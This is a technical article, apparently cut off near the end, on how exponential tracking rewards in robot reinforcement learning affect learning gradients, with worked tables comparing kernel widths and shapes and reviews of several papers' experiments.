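# Reward shaping with exponential terms in reinforcement learning: design, learning gradients and failures

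## What reward shaping is and why exponential terms are used

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Reward shaping means adding to the reward, or changing how it is graded, so that an agent that cannot yet do the task still gets feedback on whether it is getting closer. In robotics, the graded part of the reward is very often an exponential of an error. It equals 1 when the robot does exactly what the designer asked and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

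Suppose a simulated four-legged robot is commanded to walk forward at 1 metre per second. At the start of training, it moves almost at random and mostly falls over. It has to learn to walk from the reward alone.

### States, actions and returns

The state s describes the robot at one instant: its joint angles, body speed and tilt, and the commanded speed. The action a is what the robot does next, usually a target angle for each joint. The simulator then advances by a short step and produces a new state s′ and a reward r. A policy π is a rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the robot samples its next action from that distribution.

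Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) train legged robots with PPO, the field's usual algorithm, using γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds. With these values, a reward 100 steps (two seconds) away counts 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

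The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. If the robot's expected return in mid-stride is 40, and a slightly longer push from the hind legs raises it to 43, that push has an advantage of +3.

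Policy-gradient methods learn from the advantage. Let θ stand for the network's weights and J(θ) for the expected return. Leaving aside the sum over time steps, the direction in which to move the weights is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

*APEX* (Sood, Nakhwa et al., 2025) gives the more general version, in which any function of the state can replace V(s) as the baseline. The method runs the policy, finds which sampled actions did better than average, and makes those more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

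Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large policy changes by giving no further credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, 20 per cent in the settings of Sabatini and colleagues. They call PPO the "de facto standard" for training legged robots. In their set-up, 8,192 simulated robots take 24 steps each, which yields 196,608 samples. PPO makes five passes over these samples, discards them, and starts again with the updated policy. It uses only the reward values at the states the robots happened to visit, not the formula that produced them. If every action in a state leads to the same return, every advantage there is zero and the reward provides no gradient for changing the policy in that state.

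### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and what the designer wanted

That last case is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a robot gets a sparse reward, which is 1 whenever its speed is within 0.05 m/s of the command and 0 otherwise. This describes success accurately, but a robot that has never walked will get 0 step after step. A dense reward gives different values to different degrees of failure, so shuffling forward at 0.3 m/s gets a higher reward than standing still, and the learning algorithm has a direction in which to improve.

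Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes shaping as an addition. The environment supplies a task reward R, the designer adds a term F, the agent trains on R + F, and its performance counts only on R. (For one family of F, potential-based shaping, a theorem guarantees under stated conditions that the best policies stay the same.)

On a walking robot that clean separation is mostly a fiction. Nobody has an R for "walks at 1 m/s in a way I would put on hardware". Three different things need names here:

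- The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it as a reward.
- The *specified reward* is the function the agent actually trains on, all terms included.
- A *shaping term* is a component of the specified reward that is there to guide learning, not because anyone wants it for itself.

A reward for lifting the feet is clearly a shaping term. The speed term is harder to classify because it defines part of the objective and its graded form also guides learning.

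*MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) shows the gap between the first two in experiments on a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Trained on a reward with two terms, one for tracking the commanded velocity and one for forward progress, the robot learned to vibrate its legs. When a quarter of the stored experience came from a conventional controller that already trots, the robot learned to trot on the same reward. The two policies earned similar returns, but an engineer would deploy only the one that trots. The usual remedy is to add more terms to the reward, and the shaped reward that *MPC-Injection* uses for comparison has twenty-one.

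### Two forms of the kernel

The error e is the distance between what the robot does and its target, here actual minus commanded speed. The Gaussian form of the exponential kernel is

reward = w · exp(−e²/σ²)

where w is the term's weight and the width σ sets how much error the kernel tolerates. The second form leaves the error unsquared:

reward = w · exp(−x/σ)

where x is any error that cannot go below zero, such as the absolute value of e. It suits one-sided errors too. In the humanoid work *SSR* (2026) one term of this kind concerns the sideways distance between the feet: it stays at its maximum as long as the feet are far enough apart and decays only with the shortfall.

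For the robot under a 1 m/s command, with σ = 0.5 and w = 1, the two forms give:

| Actual speed (m/s) | Error | exp(−e²/σ²) | exp(−x/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| −0.5 (backwards) | 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The two forms give the same reward when the error equals σ. For smaller errors the Gaussian form gives a higher reward, and for larger errors it falls toward zero much faster. The name a paper uses is not a reliable guide to the form. For example, *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses the term "Gaussian kernel" for exp(−‖e‖/σ), in which the error is not squared.

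The width σ can cause worse mistakes, because it is squared in some papers but not in others. Sabatini and colleagues write exp(−e²/σ²) with σ = 0.5 for both walking speed and turning rate. Sood and colleagues write exp(−e²/σ) with σ = 0.25 for turning rate, which is the same function because 0.5² = 0.25. Someone who copies the 0.25 into the squared formula gets a kernel half as wide, and for an error of 0.5 the reward drops from 0.37 to 0.018, a factor of twenty. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, add a constant κ, giving exp(−κe²/σ²), so the effective width is σ/√κ. Other authors replace σ with a multiplier on the squared error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, train humanoids with two existing motion-tracking methods, MaskedMimic and BeyondMimic, and their two reward tables use different notations. In *PDM* (2026), on imitation learning for legged robots, the multiplier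 is 0.3 to the power −2, which is equivalent to σ = 0.3 in the squared formula.

Converted to one convention, the entries look like this:

| Source | Tracked quantity | As written | σ in exp(−e²/σ²) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabatini and colleagues | horizontal velocity | exp(−e²/σ²), σ = 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 or 1.5, by robot |
| Xing and colleagues, two-term reward | velocity, vertical speed included | exp(−e²/0.25) | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 |
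| Sood and colleagues | linear velocity | exp(−e²/σ), σ = 0.3 | 0.55 m/s | 1.0 |
| Sood and colleagues | turning rate | exp(−e²/σ), σ = 0.25 | 0.5 rad/s | 0.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, MaskedMimic | body position | exp(−100e²) | 0.1 m | 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, BeyondMimic | reference body position | exp(−e²/0.3²) | 0.3 m | 0.5 |
| *PDM* | root position | exp(−αe²), α = 0.3⁻² | 0.3 m | 0.5 |

These works date from late 2025 to November 2026 and come from different groups working on different robots and tasks. They don't cover the whole field, but they agree closely. For walking speed, three groups using different notations chose values within a tenth of each other. *HuMBLE* (2026), another tracking system, combines the exponential with a quadratic penalty for large deviations.

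### Why designers like it

Sleiman and colleagues write that a quadratic penalty would also have worked as a tracking reward. Their reasons for choosing the exponential, which they state rather than measure, are that it gives a dense, bounded signal that varies smoothly with the error and emphasizes accuracy near the reference motion.

Boundedness is the most practical of these properties. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) contrasts penalising the tracking error directly with using the kernel, which equals 1 at an exact match and decays smoothly towards 0. A term's weight is therefore the most it can contribute in one step. On the ANYmal robots of Sabatini and colleagues, the velocity term has weight 1.0 and the turning term 0.5, so perfect tracking earns 1.5 per step and a designer can easily see how large a joint torque penalty must be to compete with it. A plain penalty of −e² has no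 lower bound. A robot thrown sideways at 3 m/s loses 9 in one step, which can outweigh the differences between good and mediocre walking in the rest of the batch.

A smooth reward is useful because small improvements produce small increases in reward, which the sparse reward did not provide. The kernel does this only over part of its range, because its slope shrinks towards zero both far from the target and at the target.

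The effect of the width also depends on how large the errors are. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still under a 1 m/s command collects 2 per cent of the maximum reward, but under a 0.5 m/s command it collects 37 per cent. Xing and colleagues, whose controller data cover forward commands of up to 0.5 m/s, report that the algorithms they tested that reuse old experience did not learn to walk without the separate forward-progress term, while PPO did. They do not isolate the cause, but a large reward for standing still is unlikely to have helped.

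### Does shaping help at all?

Designers seldom remove the shaping to see what difference it makes. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) did so in *NFQ2.0*, using a physical cart-pole, in which the controller moves a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Hitting the end of the rail has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and an ordinary step has a cost of 0.01. In the shaped version, whenever the cart is near the middle of the rail, the step cost follows the cosine of the pole's angle, from 0.01 with the pole hanging down to 0 with the pole upright. In the unshaped version, the step cost is 0 inside a goal zone and 0.01 elsewhere in the working area. By their formula, the zone reaches about 66 degrees to either side of upright, so it was not an especially small target.

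All five training runs succeeded with the shaped cost, and the best policy appeared after an average of 93.2 episodes (standard deviation 15.5). Without shaping, four of five runs succeeded, after an average of 161.5 episodes (standard deviation 70.6), and the fifth never reached the goal in 300 episodes. The 161.5 average excludes that failed run, so it understates the difference.

The individual runs are more informative than the averages. One unshaped run had its best policy by episode 76, sooner than the typical shaped run. The other unshaped runs were held up by the wait for a first chance visit to the goal. The four successful runs first reached it around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210, and their costs fell quickly afterwards. Lange and colleagues then added a single recorded success to the initial data and left the cost unshaped. Two such runs reached their best policies after 72 and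 107 episodes, about as fast as with shaping. So on this machine shaping mostly helped with exploration, and one demonstration gave the same help. Shaping also did no measurable harm to the result. The best policies from both costs swung the pole up in nearly the same time (66 steps against 68). The shaped ones balanced it a little better, with an average deviation of 1.56 degrees against 2.20, which Lange and colleagues attribute to the flat cost inside the goal zone.

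The experiment had only five runs per condition on one machine, and it used a form of Q-learning, not PPO. The learner estimates Q(s, a) from stored experience and picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. The shape of the cosine term matters more here, because a cosine varies over the whole range of angles. When the pole is only 30 degrees up from the bottom, the cost of a step is already 7 per cent lower than when the pole hangs straight down. At the same angle, an exponential kernel centred on the upright position with a width of 0.5 radians would give about 10⁻¹², which no learner could distinguish from zero.

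## How an exponential term changes the learning gradient

The cart-pole's cosine cost and an exponential kernel differ most in how steep they are far from the target. The guidance a term gives at a particular error depends on its steepness there and on how the learning algorithm uses rewards to update the policy.

### The slope of the kernel

Differentiating the Gaussian form with respect to the error gives

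d/de exp(−e²/σ²) = −(2e/σ²) · exp(−e²/σ²)

The reward exp(−e²/σ²) has the derivative −(2e/σ²) · exp(−e²/σ²) with respect to the error e. The minus sign means that the reward falls as the error grows, and "slope" below refers to the derivative's magnitude. The slope is zero at the target, where 2e/σ² is zero. As the error grows, this factor increases while the exponential shrinks from 1, so the slope rises to a peak at e = σ/√2 (about 0.71σ) and then falls toward zero. The peak slope is √2 · exp(−1/2)/σ, or about 0.86/σ, so halving the width σ doubles the steepest slope and halves its distance from the target.

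For σ = 0.5 m/s and a weight of 1:

| Error (m/s) | Reward | Slope (reward per m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 1.36 |
| 0.35 | 0.613 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000018 |

A robot whose speed is 0.35 m/s off target gains about 0.017 in reward by reducing that error by 0.01 m/s. When the error is 2 m/s, the same reduction gains 2 × 10⁻⁸.

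Ordinary command ranges already cover much of this variation. *APEX: Learning Adaptive High-Platform Traversal for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a different work from the *APEX* of Sood and colleagues, includes a baseline whose velocity term has σ = 0.5 and a weight of 4, with commands from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. With the weight included, the slope for a humanoid that stands still is 5.9 under the slowest command and 0.59 under the fastest. A larger weight would raise both slopes but leave their ratio at ten.

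The flat top causes a different problem by letting even a small competing benefit move the optimum off target. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) considers a humanoid that is commanded to stand still but gains some other benefit, such as easier balance, from drifting forward slightly. At a small drift speed v, the kernel loses only about v²/σ², whereas the benefit grows in proportion to v, so some drift always increases the total reward. The table shows that a benefit of 0.77 reward per m/s moves the balance point to 0.1 m/s. A constant benefit above 1.72 reward per m/s exceeds the kernel's slope everywhere, so the tracking term can't hold the robot near the target. Bora's simulated humanoid, trained with σ = 0.5, crept forward on every zero command, and at 0.2 m/s of drift it collected 85 per cent of the tracking reward.

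### From reward values to a policy gradient

Most learners never compute this slope. PPO works only from reward values, so the slope has to get into the update some other way.

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give the standard derivation. Take the simplest possible case, a robot that makes a single decision. Its policy produces an error x at random, with probability density p(x; μ), where μ is the mean error. The reward is f(x). The expected reward and its derivative are

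J(μ) = ∫ p(x; μ) f(x) dx

dJ/dμ = ∫ f(x) · dp(x; μ)/dμ dx

Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, the second line becomes

dJ/dμ = E[ f(x) · d log p(x; μ)/dμ ]

This is the score-function gradient, the source of the ∇ log π in the policy-gradient formula. It differentiates the policy's probabilities, which the program can compute, and uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

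If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s (a number, not the robot's state), then d log p/dμ = (x − μ)/s², and

dJ/dμ = E[ f(x) · (x − μ) ] / s²

So the update compares the rewards on the two sides of the mean. Suppose the mean error is 1 m/s and two sampled actions give errors of 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. With σ = 0.5, their rewards are 0.039 and 0.008, and the learner makes the first action more probable because its reward is 0.031 higher. If the mean error is 2 m/s, the rewards for errors of 1.9 and 2.1 m/s differ by only 0.0000005. Adding 5 points to every action's reward would not change the expected update, unless actions affect how long an episode lasts.

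For small s, the kernel is nearly linear over the sampled errors, so f(x) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(x − μ). The constant term averages to zero in the gradient, and because E[(x − μ)²] = s², the linear term gives dJ/dμ ≈ f′(μ). The learner therefore estimates the slope of the reward from sampled values alone.

A baseline is especially important with wide kernels, because every sample gets nearly the same high reward and that shared amount contributes most of the noise in the gradient estimate. Mohamed and colleagues plot the variance of the score-function estimator for exp(−kx²), with μ and s both 1, and find that it can fall as the kernel gets narrower. At k = 0.1, which is σ ≈ 3.2, working out the integrals gives a variance of 0.56 without a baseline and 0.05 with the average reward subtracted.

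The advantage of an action includes its effects on later rewards. Suppose that one action reduces a walking robot's velocity error by 0.01 m/s for the next 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, this adds about 0.06 to the return if the error was 1 m/s, but less than a millionth if it was 2 m/s. Summing over time multiplies the signal by about 40 in both cases, which is far too little to make up for the tiny gradient in the tail.

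Soft actor-critic, which Sabatini and colleagues adapt for legged robots, trains a second network, the critic, to predict Q(s, a), and updates the policy by following the gradient of that prediction upward. The critic itself learns from reward values, so the update doesn't use the derivative of the reward formula. Differentiable simulators are the exception, because a program can differentiate the reward formula and the physics together.

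### What exploration noise does to the slope

The straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate once the noise is about as wide as the kernel. Samples then land on different parts of the kernel, and the learner follows the gradient of the reward averaged over all of them. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) describes this average as a convolution of the policy with the reward, so the noise smooths the reward.

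For the Gaussian kernel, the blurred reward has an exact formula. Up to a constant factor σ√π, exp(−e²/σ²) is a Gaussian density with variance σ²/2. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of variance s² gives another Gaussian with the variances added, σ²/2 + s². Putting the constants back,

E[reward] = σ/√(σ² + 2s²) · exp(−μ²/(σ² + 2s²))

The result is a lower and wider kernel, with σ² + 2s² in place of σ². Its slope is 2μ/(σ² + 2s²) times its value. For σ = 0.5:

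| Mean error (m/s) | Slope, no noise | Slope, s = 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.0000018 | 0.015 |

At 2 m/s, the noise makes the slope about 8,000 times larger. Near the target, it makes the slope five times smaller, so while the policy explores, the weak hold that Bora describes is even weaker.

The gain in the tail comes from rare samples. With a mean error of 2 and s = 0.5, about one sample in 44 brings the error below 1 m/s, and those samples account for seven eighths of the expected reward. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mechanism in small physical problems such as throwing a ball over a wall, where some noisy samples escape a completely flat region of the objective and reveal a direction of improvement. The paper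 also shows how a differentiable simulator can miss that direction. If the reward is a step, 0 below a threshold and 1 above, its derivative is zero at every sample, so the gradient estimate is exactly zero with no variance and looks reliable. The score-function estimate, which only compares reward values, is correct on average. A smooth kernel's derivative is not exactly zero, but at a mean error of 2 the typical sample has a slope of about 0.000002 while the average is 0.015, so a small batch will usually miss the rare samples that produce most of that average.

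All this depends on s being noise in the *error*, but a legged robot's policy adds noise to joint targets. Bora measured about 40 degrees of this noise at the ankles and 6 at the hips. The noise disturbs walking speed 50 times a second, and much of its effect presumably cancels out. If only 0.1 m/s of variation in speed is left, the formula gives a slope of about 0.000005 at 2 m/s, hardly better than with no noise.

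Blurring the objective seems to help even when sampling isn't the bottleneck. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports that more random policies led to better solutions in a small gridworld where the learner had the exact gradient. But more noise isn't always better. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) trained a simulated one-legged hopper to stand with four levels of action noise, five runs each. Training worked with noise of 0.05 and 0.5 but failed with 0.005 and 5. They attribute the failure at 0.005 to a jagged objective that the noise barely smoothed, and the failure at 5 to smoothing that erased the solution. They also trained a planar quadrotor starting from the optimal policy. Its performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered, because the optimum was a narrow spike and the noise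 averaged it away.

Their hopper had a quadratic cost, so the jaggedness came from the dynamics, not from any kernel. A smooth reward for one step does not guarantee a smooth return for an episode. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) shows this by varying a single weight of a trained network for a walking humanoid. Performance over 1,000 steps, with episodes ending at a fall, jumps up and down as the weight changes. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped the return around trained PPO policies in 27 standard environments. Along the policy-gradient direction they often found cliffs, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. The exploration formula describes what happens to the tracking term, and it no longer applies once the robot falls over.

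### PILCO: when uncertainty raises the expected reward

The same formula is at the centre of PILCO, a method that learns a probabilistic model of a machine from a few trials and improves its controller inside that model. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give it the cost

c = 1 − exp(−d²/(2σ_c²))

where d is the distance to the target. This is the exponential kernel upside down, with σ_c² = σ²/2. They call it a saturating cost, since it levels off at 1 far away. PILCO predicts a Gaussian distribution over future states, and its expected cost is one minus the expected reward above, with the spread of the prediction in place of exploration noise. The method differentiates that expression analytically, so here the kernel's formula does enter the gradient.

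Differentiating the expected reward with respect to the variance s² shows that more spread raises it exactly when μ² > σ²/2 + s². For a prediction with almost no spread, the boundary lies at σ/√2, the kernel's steepest point. Beyond this distance, extra spread puts some probability near the target, whereas closer in it only moves probability away. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that PILCO, which only minimises expected cost, therefore explores automatically while its predictions are far from the target and becomes cautious once they are near.

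When the mean error is large, spread in the error can greatly increase the expected reward. With σ = 0.5 and a mean error of 2 m/s, the expected reward peaks at 0.11 when the spread is s ≈ 1.97, compared with a ten-millionth for a robot that misses by exactly 2 m/s every time. In PILCO, most of the early spread comes from uncertainty in the learned model of the machine, so visiting uncertain states produces data that reduces the spread. A PPO policy that adjusts its own noise level has no such model, but the tracking term still gives erratic behavior a higher expected reward while tracking is bad.

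Under a quadratic cost, the expected value is μ² + s², so spread always increases it. Deisenroth and colleagues avoid the quadratic cost because it is dominated by the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory, and early in learning the predictions are too uncertain for its gradient to be much use. The exponential cost they use instead has a very flat tail. Their simulated double pendulum has two links of 1 metre each and σ_c = 0.5. With both links stretched out horizontally, the tip is 2.8 metres from its upright target, and the cost differs from 1 by about a ten-millionth.

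### What advantage normalisation can and cannot rescue

Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch before the update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual form:

Ã = (A − mean of A) / (standard deviation of A + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This looks like a cure for small slopes. If all the advantages in a batch are around a millionth, dividing by their spread brings them up to around 1. The theory in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports that reading: for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers of a language model to the same prompt, dividing by the spread acts as an adaptive step size.

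Rescaling helps if only the tracking term varies, but the advantage also contains the other reward terms and the errors of the critic, the network that estimates V(s). PPO implementations usually compute the advantage as a sum of one-step prediction errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s), with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) explain the role of λ in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus the estimate for the starting state. Below 1 (Bora uses 0.95), the later predictions remain and their errors bias the advantage. A critic error of 0.01 is about 90,000 times the tracking reward when the tracking error is 2 m/s.

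The single-decision robot shows how much this matters. With σ = 0.5 and a mean error of 2 m/s, we can count the samples needed before the standard error of the estimated gradient shrinks to the size of the gradient. We then add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to the action, to represent everything else in the advantage.

| Exploration noise s (m/s) | True gradient | Samples needed, tracking term alone | Samples needed, with added variation of 0.1 |
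|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | about 26 | about 36 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | about 140 | about 320 |

In the top row, without other variation, normalisation makes the term usable. The gradient is tiny, but a few dozen samples are enough to find its direction, so only its scale needs correcting. With the added variation, finding the direction would take roughly 185,000 of the 196,608-sample batches that Sabatini and colleagues use. Normalisation doesn't help here because it divides signal and noise by the same number, but sufficient exploration does, as the bottom row shows. At 2 m/s, the whole tracking reward is also only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is the gap between single-precision numbers just above 1. Adding it to other terms of ordinary size therefore rounds away most of its variation before learning starts.

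Most experiments on this question use language models. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true utility plus noise and concludes that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers under a learned, noisy reward, and made little difference under a sparse, noise-free one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error of the normalised gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The division works the same way for robots, but their rewards and critics are different, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

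Normalising advantages can also cause problems at the flat top of the exponential kernel. Qi and colleagues argue that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, so that updates become smaller, but that normalisation prevents this by amplifying the remaining noise. When they removed normalisation while training a language model on 1,460 solvable mathematics problems, the training reward stayed comparable and accuracy on unseen problems improved. For a robot that tracks its target speed perfectly on average, a variation of 0.05 m/s changes the tracking reward by only 0.014. If the rest of the advantage varies by 0.1, normalised updates near the target mostly reflect that variation rather than tracking.

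Batch statistics can also mislead when a few samples have very large rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that means and spreads from small minibatches are noisy. When one lucky sample holds nearly all the reward, it raises the mean and sets the divisor for the whole minibatch. Qi and colleagues note that subtracting the mean turns small positive advantages negative. A modest improvement in the same minibatch then becomes less probable.

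*KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to imitate martial-arts moves. To reduce the critic's part of the noise, it gives each reward term its own value estimate and combines these into one advantage. A separate estimate can track a small term that a single estimate of the total would miss, but it can't create a difference in reward between actions that all landed in the exponential's flat tail.

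### Very small and very large widths

As σ shrinks, the kernel turns into a sparse reward. The area under it is σ√π, so for a policy whose noise is much larger than σ, it is equivalent to a reward of 1 inside a band of total width σ√π around the target and 0 elsewhere. With σ = 0.056 m/s, this is the ±0.05 m/s band from the first section's example of a sparse reward. The kernel is steep inside the band, but hardly any samples fall there, and the expected gradient shrinks in proportion to σ.

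With a mean error of 1 m/s and exploration noise of 0.5, a hundredfold range of widths gives:

| σ (m/s) | Steepest slope, no noise | Expected reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.2 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.075 |

Sullivan and colleagues mapped the reward surfaces around trained policies for sparse-reward Atari games. They found large flat regions, and the rest of the surface was often very noisy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, the standard deviation of the return was often well above its average. *Private Eye* had a wide area of zero reward, with a much higher peak far away.

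At the other extreme, when σ is much larger than any error that occurs, the kernel is close to the first terms of its series:

exp(−e²/σ²) ≈ 1 − e²/σ²

When the error e is small relative to σ, the term exp(−e²/σ²) is approximately 1 − e²/σ². The constant 1 doesn't affect which action is better, so the term acts as a quadratic penalty with weight 1/σ². The magnitude of its slope is about 2e/σ². With σ = 5, this is 0.08 at an error of 1 m/s and 0.008 at 0.1 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the slope at 0.1 m/s is 0.77. At σ = 5, every robot therefore earns nearly the maximum reward from this term, and the other reward terms determine how it moves.

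Xie and colleagues use the tracking reward exp(−x/σ), where x is usually a mean squared error. They note that the reward stays near 1 when σ is far above the usual range of x and near 0 when σ is far below it, so in both cases it barely responds to the error. If σ is too large, a larger weight can compensate. For a term of the form w·exp(−e²/σ²), setting w = σ² gives roughly σ² − e², which is a quadratic penalty plus a constant. With σ = 5, the term can then contribute up to 25 per step. If σ is too small, a larger weight increases the reward for the rare errors that are small enough to earn it, but doesn't make them more frequent.

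## Choosing the shape of the term

Raising the weight does little for a robot in the Gaussian kernel's tail, because there is almost no slope there to multiply. Other functions of the error keep a usable slope far from the target, at the target, or both. For an error x of zero or more, the main candidates are:

- linear: −x/σ
- quadratic: −x²/σ²
- Gaussian: exp(−x²/σ²)
- unsquared exponential: exp(−x/σ)
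- Cauchy: 1/(1 + x²/σ²)
- logarithmic: −ln(x² + ε), where the small constant ε keeps the value finite at x = 0

With σ = 0.5 m/s, ε = 0.0001 and a weight of 1, their slopes (reward per m/s) are:

| Shape | At the target | 0.01 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.0000018 |
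| Unsquared exponential | 2 | 1.96 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.037 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.055 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 100 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The linear and unsquared exponential terms have a corner at zero, so the table gives their slopes just beside it. A weight scales every slope in a row by the same factor, so slopes are best compared within a row. From 0.1 to 2 m/s, the quadratic's slope grows twentyfold, while the logarithm's shrinks twentyfold.

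The shape therefore also determines which error the learner reduces first when a reward sums several errors. For errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 on the same scale, the largest contributes 77 per cent of the total slope under the quadratic, the smallest contributes 80 per cent under the logarithm, and the middle one contributes 66 per cent under the Gaussian. In *DTC*, Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) reason the same way about ANYmal robots that learn to follow a planned body motion. They expect an exponential reward to improve tracking of the start of the plan first, where errors are small, then the middle, then the end. A linear penalty would act on the whole plan at once.

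The tail matters most at the start of training. With a mean error of 2 m/s and little exploration noise, the single-decision robot from the previous section needed about 36 billion samples to find the direction that increases the Gaussian term. Under the same conditions, it would need about 720 samples with the unsquared exponential, 320 with the Cauchy kernel and two or three with the linear term.

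### Quadratic against exponential on real tasks

Experiments that change only the shape are rare. The closest comes from Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, who trained legged robots with three reward terms (command tracking, joint torque and smoothness of action) and expressed everything else, such as joint limits and gait, as constraints. Their tracking term was quadratic. On Raibo, their own four-legged robot, the policy tracked commands less accurately than one trained on a conventional reward with twelve terms and exponential tracking. They suspected the kernel, so they retrained with

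exp(−‖velocity error‖²) + exp(−1.5 · turning error²)

| Reward | Robot | Command error | Torque measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms, quadratic tracking | Raibo | 0.498 ± 0.308 | 24.8 |
| Three terms, exponential tracking | Raibo | 0.367 ± 0.290 | 29.5 |
| Twelve terms, exponential tracking | Raibo | 0.359 ± 0.354 | 30.8 |
| Three terms, exponential tracking | ANYmal C | 0.547 ± 0.380 | 60.3 |

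On Raibo, the exponential version had 26 per cent less error and used 19 per cent more torque by this measure. The table gives no quadratic result for ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy, so its result only shows how well the new reward transfers to another robot.

At equal weight and scale, an exponential is flatter than a quadratic at every nonzero error. The slope of −ke² has magnitude 2k|e|, and the slope of k·exp(−e²) has magnitude 2k|e|·exp(−e²). The extra factor is close to 1 near the target, so the two slopes agree there to first order, and it shrinks as the error grows. Kim and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that an exponential has a steeper gradient near zero than a quadratic, but that is not true of the shapes themselves.

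The weights account for the steepness. For the exponential version, Kim and colleagues raised the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03. Their algorithm standardises advantages, so the relative sizes of the terms matter, but multiplying every reward by the same number would change little. Near the target, velocity tracking became 20/6 ≈ 3.3 times as important relative to torque, and turning became 5 times as important. Above a velocity error of about 1.1 m/s, the old quadratic was steeper than the exponential.

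So the experiment changed the shape and the balance between tracking and torque together, and a designer would expect the extra torque from the change of balance alone. It did not include a quadratic with a tracking weight of about 33 and the old torque weight, which would match the exponential's slope near the target. The exponential might still do better than that quadratic, because it allows a strong pull near the target without letting a stumble dominate the batch. At an error of 2 m/s, the quadratic would subtract 133 from the reward per step, whereas the velocity part of the exponential, rescaled to the same torque weight, can never vary by more than 33.

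A second comparison seems much more decisive and turns out to be less so. Shirai, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pivoting Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations*, trained a robot arm to tip a box through 90 degrees without gripping it. With θ the angle still to go, in radians, their progress reward was

1 · (π/2 − θ) + 0.075 · θ²

They trained with each part alone and with both, first with fixed physical properties and then with the box's mass and size, the friction and other properties varying at random. The final angles, averaged over 50 test episodes, were:

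| Progress reward | Fixed properties | Random properties |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part only | 88.1° | 70.1° |
| Quadratic part only | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| Both | 88.9° | 88.2° |

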